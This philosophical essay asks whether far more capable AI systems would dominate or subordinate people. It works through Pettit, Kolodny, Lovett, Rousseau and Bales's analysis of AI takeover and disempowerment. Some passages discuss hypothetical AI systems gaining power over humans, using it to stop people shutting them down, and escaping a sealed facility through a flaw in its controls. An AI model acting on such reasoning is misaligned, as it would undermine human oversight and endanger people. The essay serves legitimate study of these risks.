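Domination does not vary with temperament in this way. Pettit says that a woman may learn only afterwards that for several years someone had the power to interfere in her life, and she will realise that she was not fully free then. The dominating party, however, does have to know about its power. Pettit argues that an agent unaware of its means of interfering cannot really interfere. So a system that could open every lock on Earth but did not know it could would not dominate anyone, though people would have good reason to worry about the day it found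 out.

The two ideals also call for different remedies. For Pettit, the usual remedy for domination is law. He gives the example of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, Pettit says, it would be enough for Torvald to be full of good will towards Nora and perhaps even to regret his power, but she would still be dominated. Pettit also thinks that the weaker party can end her subordination by refusing to submit. Oddly, this means that people who cannot change the law may have a moral duty to be defiant, and can blame themselves if they are not.

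Pettit's claim that either party can end subordination alone does not fit the conditions he reports, since any one of them is sufficient for subordination. If Torvald stops using his power and Nora is grateful to him for it, her gratitude counts as submission. If she is defiant but he keeps giving her orders, he is still exercising his power. Both would have to change to end the subordination. For the same reason, an AI system could not ensure that people were not its inferiors just by leaving them alone, and people could not ensure it just by being brave.

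Still, Pettit is right that the remedies differ. No law could restrain the idle system, but on Kolodny's view people might stop being its inferiors even if its power stayed the same. Kolodny thinks his account better explains what bothers people about having a master, and he objects to theories that count mere possibilities as wrongs. He argues that words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to another person. Pettit replies that a master is first of all someone with power, and that higher rank follows once everybody knows about that power.

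Appealing to slavery cannot settle this disagreement, because slavery involves both unchecked power and degradation. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". The idle system is a more useful case because it has unchecked power without the degradation. Anyone who is sure that people are already badly placed under it has a reason to prefer Pettit's account, while anyone who thinks that nothing is wrong until people start giving way to it, or it starts to enjoy their weakness, has a reason to prefer Kolodny's.

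### Gädeke and van Wietmarschen on social structure

Some philosophers think that even domination requires more than one agent's power over another. Dorothea Gädeke distinguishes opportunistic power, which depends on favourable circumstances, from robust power, which comes from the structure of a society. In her example, as Icardi explains, a mugger with a gun may have power over someone in a quiet corner of a park, but other people will stop and punish the mugger if they turn up. Gädeke says that this is not domination, but that it becomes domination if the mugger is a man, the victim is a woman, and the norms of a sexist society give men power over women. Pettit disagrees and thinks that an ordinary mugger can dominate his victim.

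Kolodny quotes Gädeke's view that power from "purely agent-relative resources", meaning resources that belong to the agent and not to a social position, is not domination when it is opportunistic. This seems to cover the idle system, whose power comes from its own abilities and not from any law or custom. But the mugger's power is temporary, while the idle system's is permanent because nobody is going to stop it. Perhaps the mugger seems unlike a slaveholder because his advantage will soon disappear. If so, the example does not show that lasting power has to come from social norms to count as domination. Gädeke does say that social positions constitute domination, so her theory as it stands implies that the idle system dominates nobody, but the example of the mugger gives only weak support for that implication.

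Gädeke also describes a systemic form of domination, in which norms leave someone with less power than others even though no particular person controls her. For example, a woman may avoid depending on any man and still be unable to change the norms that restrict her life. Kolodny doubts that this should be called domination, since nobody seems to be the dominator. He thinks Gädeke is describing inferiority, and that comparative power already covers such cases.

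In *What is social hierarchy?*, van Wietmarschen (2021) requires still more social structure, defining a social hierarchy as a set of norms operative in a particular group. A norm is operative when people prefer to follow it because they expect most of the others to follow it and to think that they should. The norms form a hierarchy if following them amounts to valuing people in one position more than people in another. He begins with B. R. Ambedkar's account of Poona, where Untouchables had to wear a broom at the waist to sweep away the dust they had walked on. But he does not think all hierarchies are so cruel. Tennis players form one if they expect each other to give the best players more praise and attention.

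On this account, force alone does not put one person above another. Van Wietmarschen's example is a medieval knight who rides into another lord's land and burns the villages. The peasants cannot resist him, but they owe him no loyalty or deference, and their own lord is still the one above them. The idle system resembles a knight who never leaves his castle. Van Wietmarschen also argues that if unequal power were enough, hierarchies would be everywhere, and he would rank below the president of Chile and above a factory worker in Japan in a single hierarchy. He allows that norms requiring an inequality of power would create a real hierarchy.

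The passage about unrecognised inferiority is a problem for van Wietmarschen too. As Valliere presents the objection, if nobody recognised the inferiority, nobody valued one group less because of it, so any complaint must be about the inequality of power itself. Van Wietmarschen could reply that these people were badly treated or left unprotected, and that "hierarchy" is the wrong name for this. For example, the people whose village the knight burns certainly have a complaint, but it need not be about rank.

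If van Wietmarschen is right, an AI system's behaviour matters less than what people expect of one another. Suppose a doctor who departs from a system's diagnosis has to explain herself to her colleagues, while a doctor who follows a mistaken diagnosis does not. The staff would then be treating the system's judgement as worth more than their own, and they could have developed this custom without any encouragement from the system. The custom might even be sensible if the system were usually right. That is compatible with van Wietmarschen's definition of hierarchy, which leaves open whether a particular hierarchy is bad. The custom's effect would be limited to the hospital, since he denies that anyone has a single overall standing across all their groups.

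### The comparison with an upper caste

On the relational view, the strongest argument that people could be inferior to AI systems that command nobody is based on comparative power. In a hypothetical country, thousands of these systems advise judges on sentences, banks on loans and ministries on where to build hospitals. Their advice is excellent and almost everyone follows it. One woman there owns her house, is in good health and has no business with the courts or the banks, so she has never noticed any effect on her own life. But each system has more influence over what happens to her neighbours than she or any other human will ever have.

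Her position resembles that of someone in a low caste who has no master. Each system is her superior, though none has power over her. The systems exercise their power every day, so they meet Kolodny's exercise condition, and they and she seem to belong to the same society. Their kindness doesn't make her their equal, since members of an upper caste can be kind too. She cannot join them through talent or hard work, because she was born a human being. Kolodny would reject the argument, since he thinks that only a natural person can be anyone's superior, but that restriction needs a separate defence.

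The comparison leaves out much of what makes caste objectionable. In Poona, everyone below the upper castes deferred to them, and the rules treated an Untouchable's shadow as polluting. If the advisers receive no such deference, they have little more than comparative power. Kolodny's hitchhiker example doesn't show that such power is enough to make others inferior, because racial prejudice explains who gets a lift. Suppose instead that drivers picked up only people who could read a map. Those who couldn't would be stranded just as often and might have a claim to lessons or a bus, but it is less clear that they would be anyone's inferiors. The advisers are more like the map-readers, because their influence comes from giving good advice.

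One reply is that map-reading affects one sort of journey, while the AI systems influence almost every important decision in the country, and people have no prospect of catching up. Inequalities that are tolerable when they are small and scattered may be much harder to accept when the same parties always come out ahead. Kolodny can give this reply because he treats limits on an inequality as tempering factors, which make it less objectionable. The argument from comparative power is therefore serious, but it depends heavily on how far the systems' influence extends and how closely that influence becomes tied to regard.

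Comparative power depends on more than ability. AI systems would have no influence over anyone if judges, bankers and ministers ignored their advice. A brilliant adviser whom nobody consults has less power than a dull official who allocates hospital beds. People turn a difference in ability into a difference in standing when they give the more able party a part in running their affairs.

### The three systems on the relational view

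The distant system has no power over anybody on Earth, so it has no more power over the woman's neighbours than she has. It doesn't share a society with her in any useful sense. Kolodny says that a poor person in one century need not be subordinate to a richer person in a later one, and people are similarly separated from the distant system. People might develop customs of reverence for it, and there could then be a hierarchy of sorts under van Wietmarschen's theory, provided the system counts as having a place in the group. But the customs would create the hierarchy, and people could have the same customs about a much less able system or one that did not exist.

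Whether the idle system makes anyone inferior depends on what counts as a genuine relationship. Icardi says that Kolodny requires either some interaction or membership of a common society. The idle system interacts with no one and takes no part in trade, law or conversation, and being able to ground an aircraft does not seem to make it a member of society. If the requirement is read strictly, then, even people who are terrified of the system are not its inferiors. If living within its reach is enough for a relationship, the people who defer to it are its inferiors, but their neighbours who do not defer are not. Where the system is wholly indifferent to people and they ignore it, none of the conditions that Pettit lists applies, although by his own definition it dominates all of those people.

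The provider is much more plausibly a superior. People deal with it every day, it can withhold goods from them, and it has far more power over their neighbours than they do. Its power also comes from how society arranges its supplies, so Gädeke's requirement is easier to meet. Under Kolodny's conditions, it is unclear whether a supplier that has never cut anyone off is exercising its power, but gratitude for the kind use of power clearly counts as submission. People who felt indebted to the provider for another warm winter, or who dropped a proposal because it might not like it, would have submitted. Those who thought about it no more than most people think about the water company would not have submitted. Unless the provider welcomed or exploited its position, any case for calling even these people its inferiors would have to rest on the daily supply itself being an exercise of power.

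## The view that a gap is harmless without dependence or control

On a third view of ability gaps, another party's greater ability, however great, does no harm to people who can manage alone and whom nobody controls. A party has a hold over people if it controls them or if they cannot do without it. This need matters more than anyone's rank or feelings, since people who never think about the provider still eat its food.

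### Rousseau's strong man

Rousseau makes a classic argument for this view in *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755). He distinguishes natural inequality (differences in age, health, strength and mind) from political inequality (privileges such as being richer than others or able to make them obey). An ability gap is a natural inequality, though he was writing only about humans. He wanted to show that natural inequality has almost no effect on people who live outside society.

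Rousseau imagines people scattered through a forest, each finding food and shelter alone. He offers this as a conjecture, not as history. Wit would be useless to people who never talked to each other. A strong man might steal another's fruit or take over his cave, but he could hardly make the other man obey, because the loser could go to the next tree. Rousseau then supposes that a much stronger man is lazy enough to force another to find food for them both. The strong man would have to watch his captive constantly and tie him up before going to sleep. If he turned his head at a noise, the captive would be twenty paces away and lost among the trees. Keeping a servant would be more trouble than doing the work himself. Rousseau concludes that "it is impossible to make any man a slave" without first making him unable to do without other people's help.

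But this strong man's abilities are limited, since he sleeps and noises distract him. The idle system could watch every path in the forest at once, so it could hold captive even people who needed nothing from it. Rousseau's claim that people must need the stronger party before it can subordinate them is therefore true only when the gap is fairly narrow. When the gap is vast, the stronger party can subordinate people either because they cannot do without it or because they cannot escape it.

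Another part of the argument becomes more convincing as the gap widens. Rousseau says that servitude grows out of needs on both sides, and his strong man takes a captive because he wants someone to feed him. A system that does every job better than people could easily enslave them, but it would gain nothing by doing so because it has no use for their labor.

### Lovett's conditions for domination

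Some modern republicans make dependence part of the definition of domination. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett says that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. His *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* (2016) gives the example of a weak person who depends on a much stronger one for protection, where no institution limits what the protector may do to him. A reliable police force would end his need for a protector and limit what the stronger person could do to him.

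Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, draws on both Lovett and Pettit. Besides an unchecked power to interfere, he says, domination requires three things:

- The two parties have a social relationship, meaning that what each does depends to some extent on what the other does.
- One party has more power than the other.
- The weaker party is dependent. Leaving may be possible, but the cost would be unreasonably high.

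Philosophers disagree about whether domination requires an imbalance of power. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, discusses a case that Andreas Schmidt published in 2018. In a Wild West where nobody punishes or avenges killings, everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first will almost certainly kill. Everyone has unchecked and equal power over everyone else. Schmidt thinks this is domination. MacRae disagrees, partly because nobody has a master or a lower status than the others. If MacRae is right, an ability gap could create domination, for example if one gunman became much faster than the rest. But the others would suffer because of what he could now do to them, and their position would not change if he instead became much better at algebra.

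Cotton explains in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice* that Lovett measures people's dependence by how much they believe they would lose by leaving. An employee with a private fortune does not depend on her boss, however hard she works to humour him. People can depend on someone in this sense without needing anything he supplies. Pettit notes that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. An enslaved woman may need nothing that her owner provides and still be unable to leave, because he will send men to bring her back. People likewise cannot get out of the idle system's reach, even though they do not need it. The system could therefore meet Lovett's dependence condition, but only if people have a social relationship with it.

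As Cotton reads Lovett, two parties have a social relationship only if neither has a course of action that is best whatever the other does. The buyer and seller of a newspaper at a busy station do not have one, because neither flattery nor rudeness will change the price. Cotton objects that this test excludes some serious wrongs. For example, a factory pours its waste onto a neighbouring farm. The farmer cannot shame the owner, a corporation without a conscience, and its guards and lawyers make his threats useless. He cannot pay it to stop, because it wants him off the land. Nothing he does makes any difference, so by this test the two have no social relationship and the factory does not dominate him.

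This objection is even more serious when the stronger party is a vastly superior AI system. On Cotton's reading, the idle system could dominate people if it might react to something they did, but not if nothing they did could ever affect it, even though its power over them would be the same. It is hard to accept that a party can stop dominating people just because they cannot influence it at all. Blunt's looser wording may avoid this result. If influence in one direction is enough for a relationship, the farmer has one with the factory, because the waste affects what he can grow. People would likewise have a relationship with the idle system once they had to plan around what it might do.

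Lovett's idea of arbitrary power also differs from Pettit's. According to Blunt, Lovett calls power arbitrary only when no impartial rules constrain its holder from outside. If the provider could not break published rules that fixed how much electricity each household received, Lovett could say that its power was not arbitrary, even if the households had no influence over the rules. Pettit would care whether the rules compelled the provider to respect the households' interests.

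An ability gap can also make people dependent by changing what they expect. Lovett argues that people will give up some of their freedom from domination to meet their basic needs, as undocumented workers do when they put themselves at the mercy of a boss. But what people consider a basic need varies between societies, and the success of the better-off can raise everyone's standard. Suppose the provider's medicine makes it normal to live to 120. People who once thought 80 years was a good life may come to see it as a terrible deprivation, and no longer consider giving up the provider. They would then be more dependent than before, even if their own farms and hospitals were as good as ever.

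Competition between providers would not end people's dependence on the systems as a group. If twenty rival systems supplied the same food and medicine, people could leave any one of them without losing anything, so none would dominate anyone by Lovett's test. But leaving all twenty would be as hard as leaving the original provider. Nineteenth-century labour republicans made a similar complaint about wage labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a labour journal's remark that a worker without land or tools "cannot produce without giving himself a boss", though such a worker may be free to refuse any particular boss.

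### Bales on gaining power and taking it away

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines the argument that humans will probably lose power because AI systems will acquire a great deal of it, and whenever one party gains power another loses it. Bales thinks this argument relies on an equivocation, because "power" means something different in each premise.

Money, energy and computing equipment are useful for almost any goal, which is the reason for expecting AI systems to acquire power. This is a claim about power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, and her patients gain years in which to do what they want. Power-over is different, since one party can gain it only if someone else becomes subject to it. Yet it would be odd to say that a basketball coach disempowers his players by deciding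 how they train and where they play, since he has their consent and works for their benefit. Bales therefore uses "domination" only for power-over that is illegitimate.

He distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over humans.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to make good lives for themselves, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form friendships.
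- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Power-to can still lead to dependence or control. A system might use its wealth and technology to gain power over people, either to secure their labour or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. But it might trade with them instead of using force. Nations often trade for what they could try to seize, because even the winner of a war suffers losses. A system might likewise prefer to hire people, who could retaliate against an attack with the help of other AI systems. A well-paid job could even leave them with more power to live as they like. Bales adds that trade can also be a means of control. Critics accuse both the World Bank and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to control weaker countries.

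An AI system could incapacitate people without controlling them, by taking the land, metals and energy that they need. Bales thinks the danger depends largely on the scope of the system's goals. A system whose goal is to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, always has a use for more. Even systems that each need little can be dangerous if there are enough of them, as when locusts strip a field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, gives an extreme example when he remarks that people are made of atoms which an AI could use for something else. Bales replies that nobody has established that AI systems will have such insatiable goals. If they did, Rousseau's robbed man could not rely on finding another tree.

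People could be disenfranchised if AI systems gained power over them or left them with too few resources to build a civilisation worth having. This could also happen while people kept everything they needed, if AI systems controlled most of the remaining resources.

Bales also gives a reason why a very capable system might not control people. A weak system could not control them, and a very strong one would have little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger. Only a system between these extremes, in what he calls the "Goldilocks zone", would have both the means and a reason to control people. If AI systems improve gradually, some may pass through that zone and take control for a time, then leave people alone once they no longer need to rule them. There may also be no such zone, if any system able to overpower people would be too capable to need them.

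This supports Rousseau's point about the strong man, but only within two limits. First, a system with no reason to interfere with people may still be able to. Bales thinks it plausible that very capable systems in charge of armies and economies would have illegitimate power over people even if they never used it, though he sets that kind of domination aside and concentrates on power that systems exercise. Second, a system that doesn't need people has one less reason to be careful with them. The farmer who sells his horses after buying a tractor no longer needs to control them, but he also has no reason to keep their pasture instead of ploughing it.

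### A worked example

The invented figures below illustrate the difference between ability and power-over. If V(a) is the best result B can reach when A does a, then A's power over B is the difference between the highest and lowest values of V(a) across everything A might do, or max V(a) − min V(a).

Suppose each of the three AI systems can attain 1,000 on its own, and people can attain 10 on their own. The distant system cannot affect people, so they get 10. The idle system can leave them with their 10 or block everything they try, leaving them with 0. The provider's supplies raise them to 100. If the provider stops supplying them, they fall back to 10, ignoring the bad years while they rebuild their farms and power stations.

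| | System alone | People's best result if the system is most favourable | People's best result if it is least favourable | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant system | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Idle system | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Provider | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Provider, after people lose skills | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| Provider, with a good fallback | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The spreads are calculated without the figure of 1,000, so they would stay the same if each system could attain a million and nothing else changed. But the provider's ability limits how much it can offer. If it became more capable and raised people to 500, the spread would grow to 490, although people would be richer than ever.

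The provider's power depends just as much on what people can do without the provider. In the fourth row, people have forgotten how to farm and run power stations, so they could reach only 4 alone, and the spread rises to 96 even though the provider hasn't changed. Rousseau thought that tools had already had this effect. He wrote that a civilised man with his machines would easily beat a savage, but would lose if both were naked and unarmed. In the last row, people have kept enough farms and power stations of their own to reach 90, and the provider's power over them shrinks to 10.

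The spread measures how much depends on another party's conduct, but not how bad the outcome could be. By this measure, the provider in its original form has nine times as much power over people as the idle system, but only the idle system can push people below what they could reach alone. The provider with a good fallback has the same spread as the idle system, yet it can take away only a tenth of what people have, while the idle system can take all of it. Anyone who thinks the idle system is worse to live alongside must give extra weight to losses that leave people worse off than they would be if that system did not exist.

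### Whether withholding help is interference

If the provider stopped its supplies, people would lose options they have now but keep every option they could create without the provider. Whether stopping would remove an option, and so be interference, depends on whether the right comparison is with the options people have now or with those they could create on their own.

Suppose a woman is struggling in a river. One man sees her and walks on. Another throws her a rope, so she stops swimming towards a branch, and then he lets go. The second man has also taken away her chance of reaching the branch, which she might have done without him. The provider is more like the second man if people closed their farms because it assured them that supplies would continue. In the row where they have lost their skills, they are left with 4 when the provider stops, but would have had 10 if they had never relied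 on it. Stopping would then be very close to removing an option. The charge is weaker if the provider had urged people to keep their farms and they closed them anyway.

In the table, the idle system can only block people or leave them alone. A system that can out-build everyone could presumably also cure their diseases and give them cheap energy. If all the help it might give counted, including help that nobody has ever received, people's best result could be as high as 1,000, and the spread would rise from 10 to 1,000. The spread would also grow with the system's ability, so any vastly capable system within reach would have vast power over people just because it could help them and did not. This is the closest the example comes to showing that an ability gap is enough, though the system must still be within reach.

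By the same reasoning, however, a surgeon on holiday has power over everyone in town with a bad knee. Some of them might be polite to her in case she offers to operate, but they don't depend on her, because they would lose nothing by never dealing with her. Lovett's dependence condition separates them from patients who need her to continue a treatment she has already begun. People living near the idle system don't meet the condition either, because although they would like its help, they have not arranged their lives around receiving it.

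Cotton objects that a theory of justice concerned only with domination neglects needy people whom nobody is in a position to dominate. A destitute man whom no employer will hire has no boss to dominate him, but he still needs food. Similarly, if the idle system could cure a dying man without effort and did nothing, he might have a serious complaint, assuming that an AI system can have duties. He would have the same complaint against a neighbour of equal standing who kept a spare dose in a drawer, because in both cases he needed the cure and the other party could easily have supplied it. So a duty to help him does not show that he is beneath whoever fails to help.

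### Losing a say without being subordinate

People who neither depend on AI systems nor are controlled by them could still lose something important. In one of the scenarios that Bales calls disenfranchisement, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilisation. The systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about human flourishing, or because human weapons make an attack too risky. People govern themselves and live well, but they have no say in most of what civilisation does.

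It would be hard to call these people subordinate. The systems give them no orders, and in the version with weapons people can defend their independence. They are like the inhabitants of an island that once handled most of a region's trade and still has its own parliament after the trade has moved elsewhere. The islanders have lost influence, but no outsider rules them. If such a loss matters, an ability gap without dependence or control is not always harmless, though it may still put nobody beneath anyone else.

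Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole, whereas subordination is a complaint that a particular person has about her own position. Most people have no noticeable influence on the course of civilisation now, and a farmer's life might be the same after humanity lost its influence. Bales also leaves open how bad disenfranchisement would be. By his definition, humanity's influence could consist of a single dictator's whims, and he points out that losing democratic control is different from a cruel dictator losing power.

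The gap causes this loss only if the systems use their abilities. In the galaxy scenario, they occupy places that people might have wanted to settle. The distant system takes no such places. If it used up stars that humans could one day have reached, it would take a choice away from people, and it would no longer be a system that cannot affect them.

Yudkowsky's complaint in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) comes closer to being about ability itself. He discusses Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful society run by kindly superintelligences called Minds. Its citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years. The Minds sometimes use people as pawns, but Yudkowsky thinks there would be a problem even if they stopped, because they "usurp the role of main character". He finds the same flaw in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, where the lion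 Aslan could have defeated the White Witch without the four children. He suggests that people would rather live without the Minds if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom.

His explanation is that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Rousseau thought people in the forest were safe from servitude because nobody needed anybody. Yudkowsky adds that the same lack of mutual need can leave people with nothing important to do. One reader of his essay replied that the Minds would still gain from trading with humans, just as a country that is better at making everything can gain from trading with a less productive one. Another answered that this depends on what is scarce. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets from one unit of materials, while a human can make only one of either from it. The Mind would then do better to keep the materials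 and make everything itself.

Yudkowsky believes the universe is so large that minds far greater than his already exist somewhere, but this does not trouble him. He objects to superintelligences on the same "playing field" as people, so he should have no objection to the distant system. The idle system is nearer, but it takes no part in human affairs, and patients still need human doctors because it will not treat them. His objection does apply to the provider, which takes over farming and medicine and leaves people with less that anyone needs them to do.

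Yudkowsky considers the objection that people could not keep the Culture's wealth without the Minds. He replies that this makes the Minds a drawback people accept in exchange for the wealth. Someone might think the exchange worthwhile, much as Luck accepts domination by a system that interferes only when it should. Yudkowsky does not want to prevent greater minds from ever existing, but he would like existing people to become more intelligent at a pace that suits them and then decide what kinds of minds to create.

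Bales argues that in a mixed society where AI systems outnumbered humans and had moral status, it might be just for the systems to make most of the decisions. But that would not mean people should want such a society while they could still choose whether to create the systems.

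## Whether a power that is never used counts

Neorepublicans think the idle system dominates everyone, even though it has never blocked a choice. On Kolodny's view, it may not subordinate anyone. The two sides can agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether people have a complaint.

### The charge of objecting to mere possibilities

Kolodny calls the republican view "possibilism". In a passage Pettit quotes, he describes the complaint about a kind master as being that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". Kolodny thinks people should object to what happens in the actual world. He also thinks that if the mere possibility of mistreatment counts as domination, domination is everywhere. A large enough group of neighbours could overpower any woman if they all decided to, so that group would dominate her, as would every other group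 of the same size.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, had already turned this thought into an argument against Pettit. Pettit wants the state to protect people from one another, and the people to control the state so that it doesn't dominate them. In the last resort, they control it by being ready to resist and even overthrow it. Nobody can do this alone, so the power must belong to people acting together. But a group that can bring down a state can also crush any one of its members. Only the group's restraint protects that person, and Pettit does not accept restraint as protection, since a kind slaveholder shows restraint too. Simpson concludes that either the state or the people must dominate each citizen.

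Simpson supports this with the case of a slave who has three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. In one version, one master is ready to interfere and the others refuse to help. In the second, all three are kind. Simpson says the slave is dominated in both, because he would be wise to stay on good terms with all three masters. He also imagines a Dalit, a member of the castes once called Untouchable, drawing water from a well that upper castes use. Villagers used to attack Dalits for this. Now every villager sincerely rejects caste, and the man draws his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and by Pettit's standard that cannot make him free.

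Simpson concludes that republicans should stop requiring an external check on every power to interfere, because people who live together always depend on one another's virtue and freedom has to be compatible with that dependence. If he is right, the idle system is less unusual than it seems, since people already live among others who could gang up on them. A system as trustworthy as decent neighbours might then leave people as free as they are now, and the issue would be whether anyone could trust it that much.

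### The reply from Lovett and Pettit

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that a collection of people who might act together does not yet have the ability to do so. Their example is a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Any two local residents could successfully attack her together, but neither could alone. Even if two of them want to, they can't do it unless each knows what the other wants and they share a plan for where and when to meet. In a healthy society, trying to recruit strangers for an assault is also risky.

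On Lovett and Pettit's account, a group dominates someone if it has the shared knowledge and the plan needed to interfere with them and lacks only the wish. They call such a group a capable team. They imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. Each white customer knows that the others will back him up if he tells the Black customer to leave, so the white customers dominate the Black customer even if nobody says a word. The citizens of a good democracy are a capable team against a government that breaks the constitution, because protesters can expect support, but not against a randomly chosen citizen, because anyone who tried to raise a mob against her would meet opposition.

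The reply is convincing about strangers in a park, but less so about three masters who see one another every day. Lovett and Pettit accept that such masters might easily come to an agreement, and that the slave might have good reason to fear them. They say he would fear a power the masters might soon have, which is not yet domination, but that difference might not reassure him much.

None of this applies to the idle system, which knows what it can do and needs no partner. It might not apply either to a large population of AI systems in which no single system could overpower people but several together could. The jogger is safe partly because her neighbours don't know what the others are thinking, but copies of the same program might be much better at predicting what the others would do.

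Pettit has since generalized the point by distinguishing cases where an existing agent can interfere with someone from cases where such an agent might only come along later. People have reason to worry in both cases, and more reason as interference becomes more likely. But only when the agent already has the power can they also complain that they are under its power now, and that complaint does not depend on how likely the agent is to act. Pettit notes that Kolodny himself describes power as a matter of what someone can do as well as what they do.

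A power can be real even if it is never used, just as a loaded gun in a drawer differs from an unloaded one even if nobody ever fires either. This answers the charge that republicans object to something unreal. But it doesn't show that a power is bad in itself when its holder is almost certain never to use it, which is what the critics really doubt.

### A system that does not yet have the means

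A system with the same abilities as the idle system could not affect anyone outside if it ran in a sealed building, with no network connection and no machines to control. Pettit's second category includes an agent that already exists but has yet to gain the resources it would need. By his account, the sealed system dominates nobody outside, though people should worry about it in proportion to the chance that it gets out.

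Whether a confined AI system dominates people depends largely on how it could get out. If it could leave only after a technician connected a cable, and it had no way of influencing the technician, it would lack the power to interfere. If it had instead found a flaw in the building's controls and could get out within ten minutes whenever it liked, it would lack only the wish to interfere, like the customers in the café. A slaveholder still dominates his slaves when his whip is in the next room, and this system would likewise already dominate people.

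The hardest case is a system that has never looked for a way out but would find one within a week if it tried. Pettit holds that a dominator must know about its power, so on his view this system dominates nobody yet. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that powers of this kind are likely to be discovered. Pettit accepts the second point but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to begin.

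An ordinary person who wants power over others may need years to get it, if he ever does. A wider gap in ability would probably shorten that delay. With a vast gap, there may be little practical difference between a system that already has the power to interfere and one that could work out how to get it. This is where Pettit's theory comes closest to treating ability itself as domination, although even the most able system would still need some way to reach people, which the distant system lacks.

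### Freedom and the probability of interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who both think of freedom as the absence of interference, agree that a powerful neighbour can make a person less free. But they think he does so only to the extent that he is likely to interfere. Kramer invented the example of the gentle giant who leaves everyone alone. According to Simpson, Kramer says the giant dominates people without reducing their freedom.

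Simple arithmetic shows where this view differs from Pettit's. Let *h* be the chance that a powerful agent turns hostile in a given year, and *s* the chance that something stops it if it does. The chance that it interferes that year is *h* × (1 − *s*). The figures below are invented.

| | Chance of turning hostile (*h*) | Chance of being stopped (*s*) | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong neighbour | 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
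| Idle system | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column matters most to Carter and Kramer. They could still say that the idle system is the greater threat to freedom, because it could block every choice, while the neighbour can block only a gateway. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year also adds up to about 5% over fifty years, so the system would affect lifelong plans much more than short-term ones.

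Republicans care about probability too, but mainly about *s*. Lovett and Pettit say that protecting someone means making a powerful agent less likely to interfere, however much it wants to. The protection has to work if the agent turns hostile, even if it probably never will. By this standard, the neighbour is fairly well checked and the idle system is not checked at all. If the chance of the system turning hostile fell to one in a million, Carter and Kramer would say people had become freer, while Pettit would say they were still dominated.

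Republicans object that if freedom depended on the probability of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer can reply that freedom depends on which combinations of options are open to a person. A slave may be able to speak his mind, and he may be able to avoid a beating, but he cannot be sure of doing both, even if he flatters his master. People living near an idle and completely indifferent system, by contrast, can say and do whatever they like, in any combination, without making interference more likely. Carter and Kramer would therefore consider them almost as free as if the system did not exist, and the objection about flattery gives no reason to disagree.

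Simpson suspects that the two sides may be unable to settle their disagreement. He compares "She will not interfere, but she could" with "She could interfere, but she will not". Both sentences describe the same woman, but the first makes her sound like a master and the second makes her sound harmless.

### Laborde on risk

Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, tries to determine when probability should count. She thinks it is irrelevant to slavery, because law, custom and other slaveholders support the master whether or not he is likely to be cruel. She also thinks it is irrelevant to an ordinary mugger in a well-policed country, who may succeed once but cannot count on anyone's support. What she calls contingent domination falls between these cases, as when a woman runs past a group of men in a London park at night or a Black man meets a police patrol. The law is on the potential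 victim's side, but prejudice may lead other people to help an attacker or look away. The potential attackers have only a latent power, and Laborde thinks it makes people unfree in proportion to the chance that it will become real.

By this reasoning, probability matters to people living near the sealed system, whose power is latent, but it does not affect whether the idle system dominates them. Laborde leaves out beings with superhuman abilities, such as the gentle giant, because hardly any human can subdue others without help. But she allows that a powerful state might dominate weaker ones without the support of laws or customs, and the idle system is in a similar position.

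Laborde also asks who should estimate the risk. Statistics about the average citizen are of little use to the man facing the patrol. His risk may depend on his age, his clothes and the neighbourhood he comes from, and there are endless ways to define the group he belongs to. She therefore relies on what people are warranted in believing, given evidence they could share with others. This includes what they have learned from living with the danger, such as the advice Black parents in the United States give their children about the police. But a belief is not warranted in her sense if the evidence behind it is misleading.

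The risk from a vastly more capable AI system would be harder still to estimate, because nobody has lived beside one. People would have to base their estimates on the behaviour of weaker systems, and they could not be sure that those were similar enough to compare.

### A system that could never want to interfere

Suppose the idle system's designers gave it a character that made it incapable of wanting to interfere with people, rather than just a strong preference for leaving them alone. Then *h* would be exactly zero.

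Sparrow admits that such a system pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. If it could interfere with people if it wanted to, but is certain never to want to, he says they are still subject to its will and therefore unfree. If its design makes that desire impossible, so that it cannot act against them, they remain free. But Sparrow doubts that something with such limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent.

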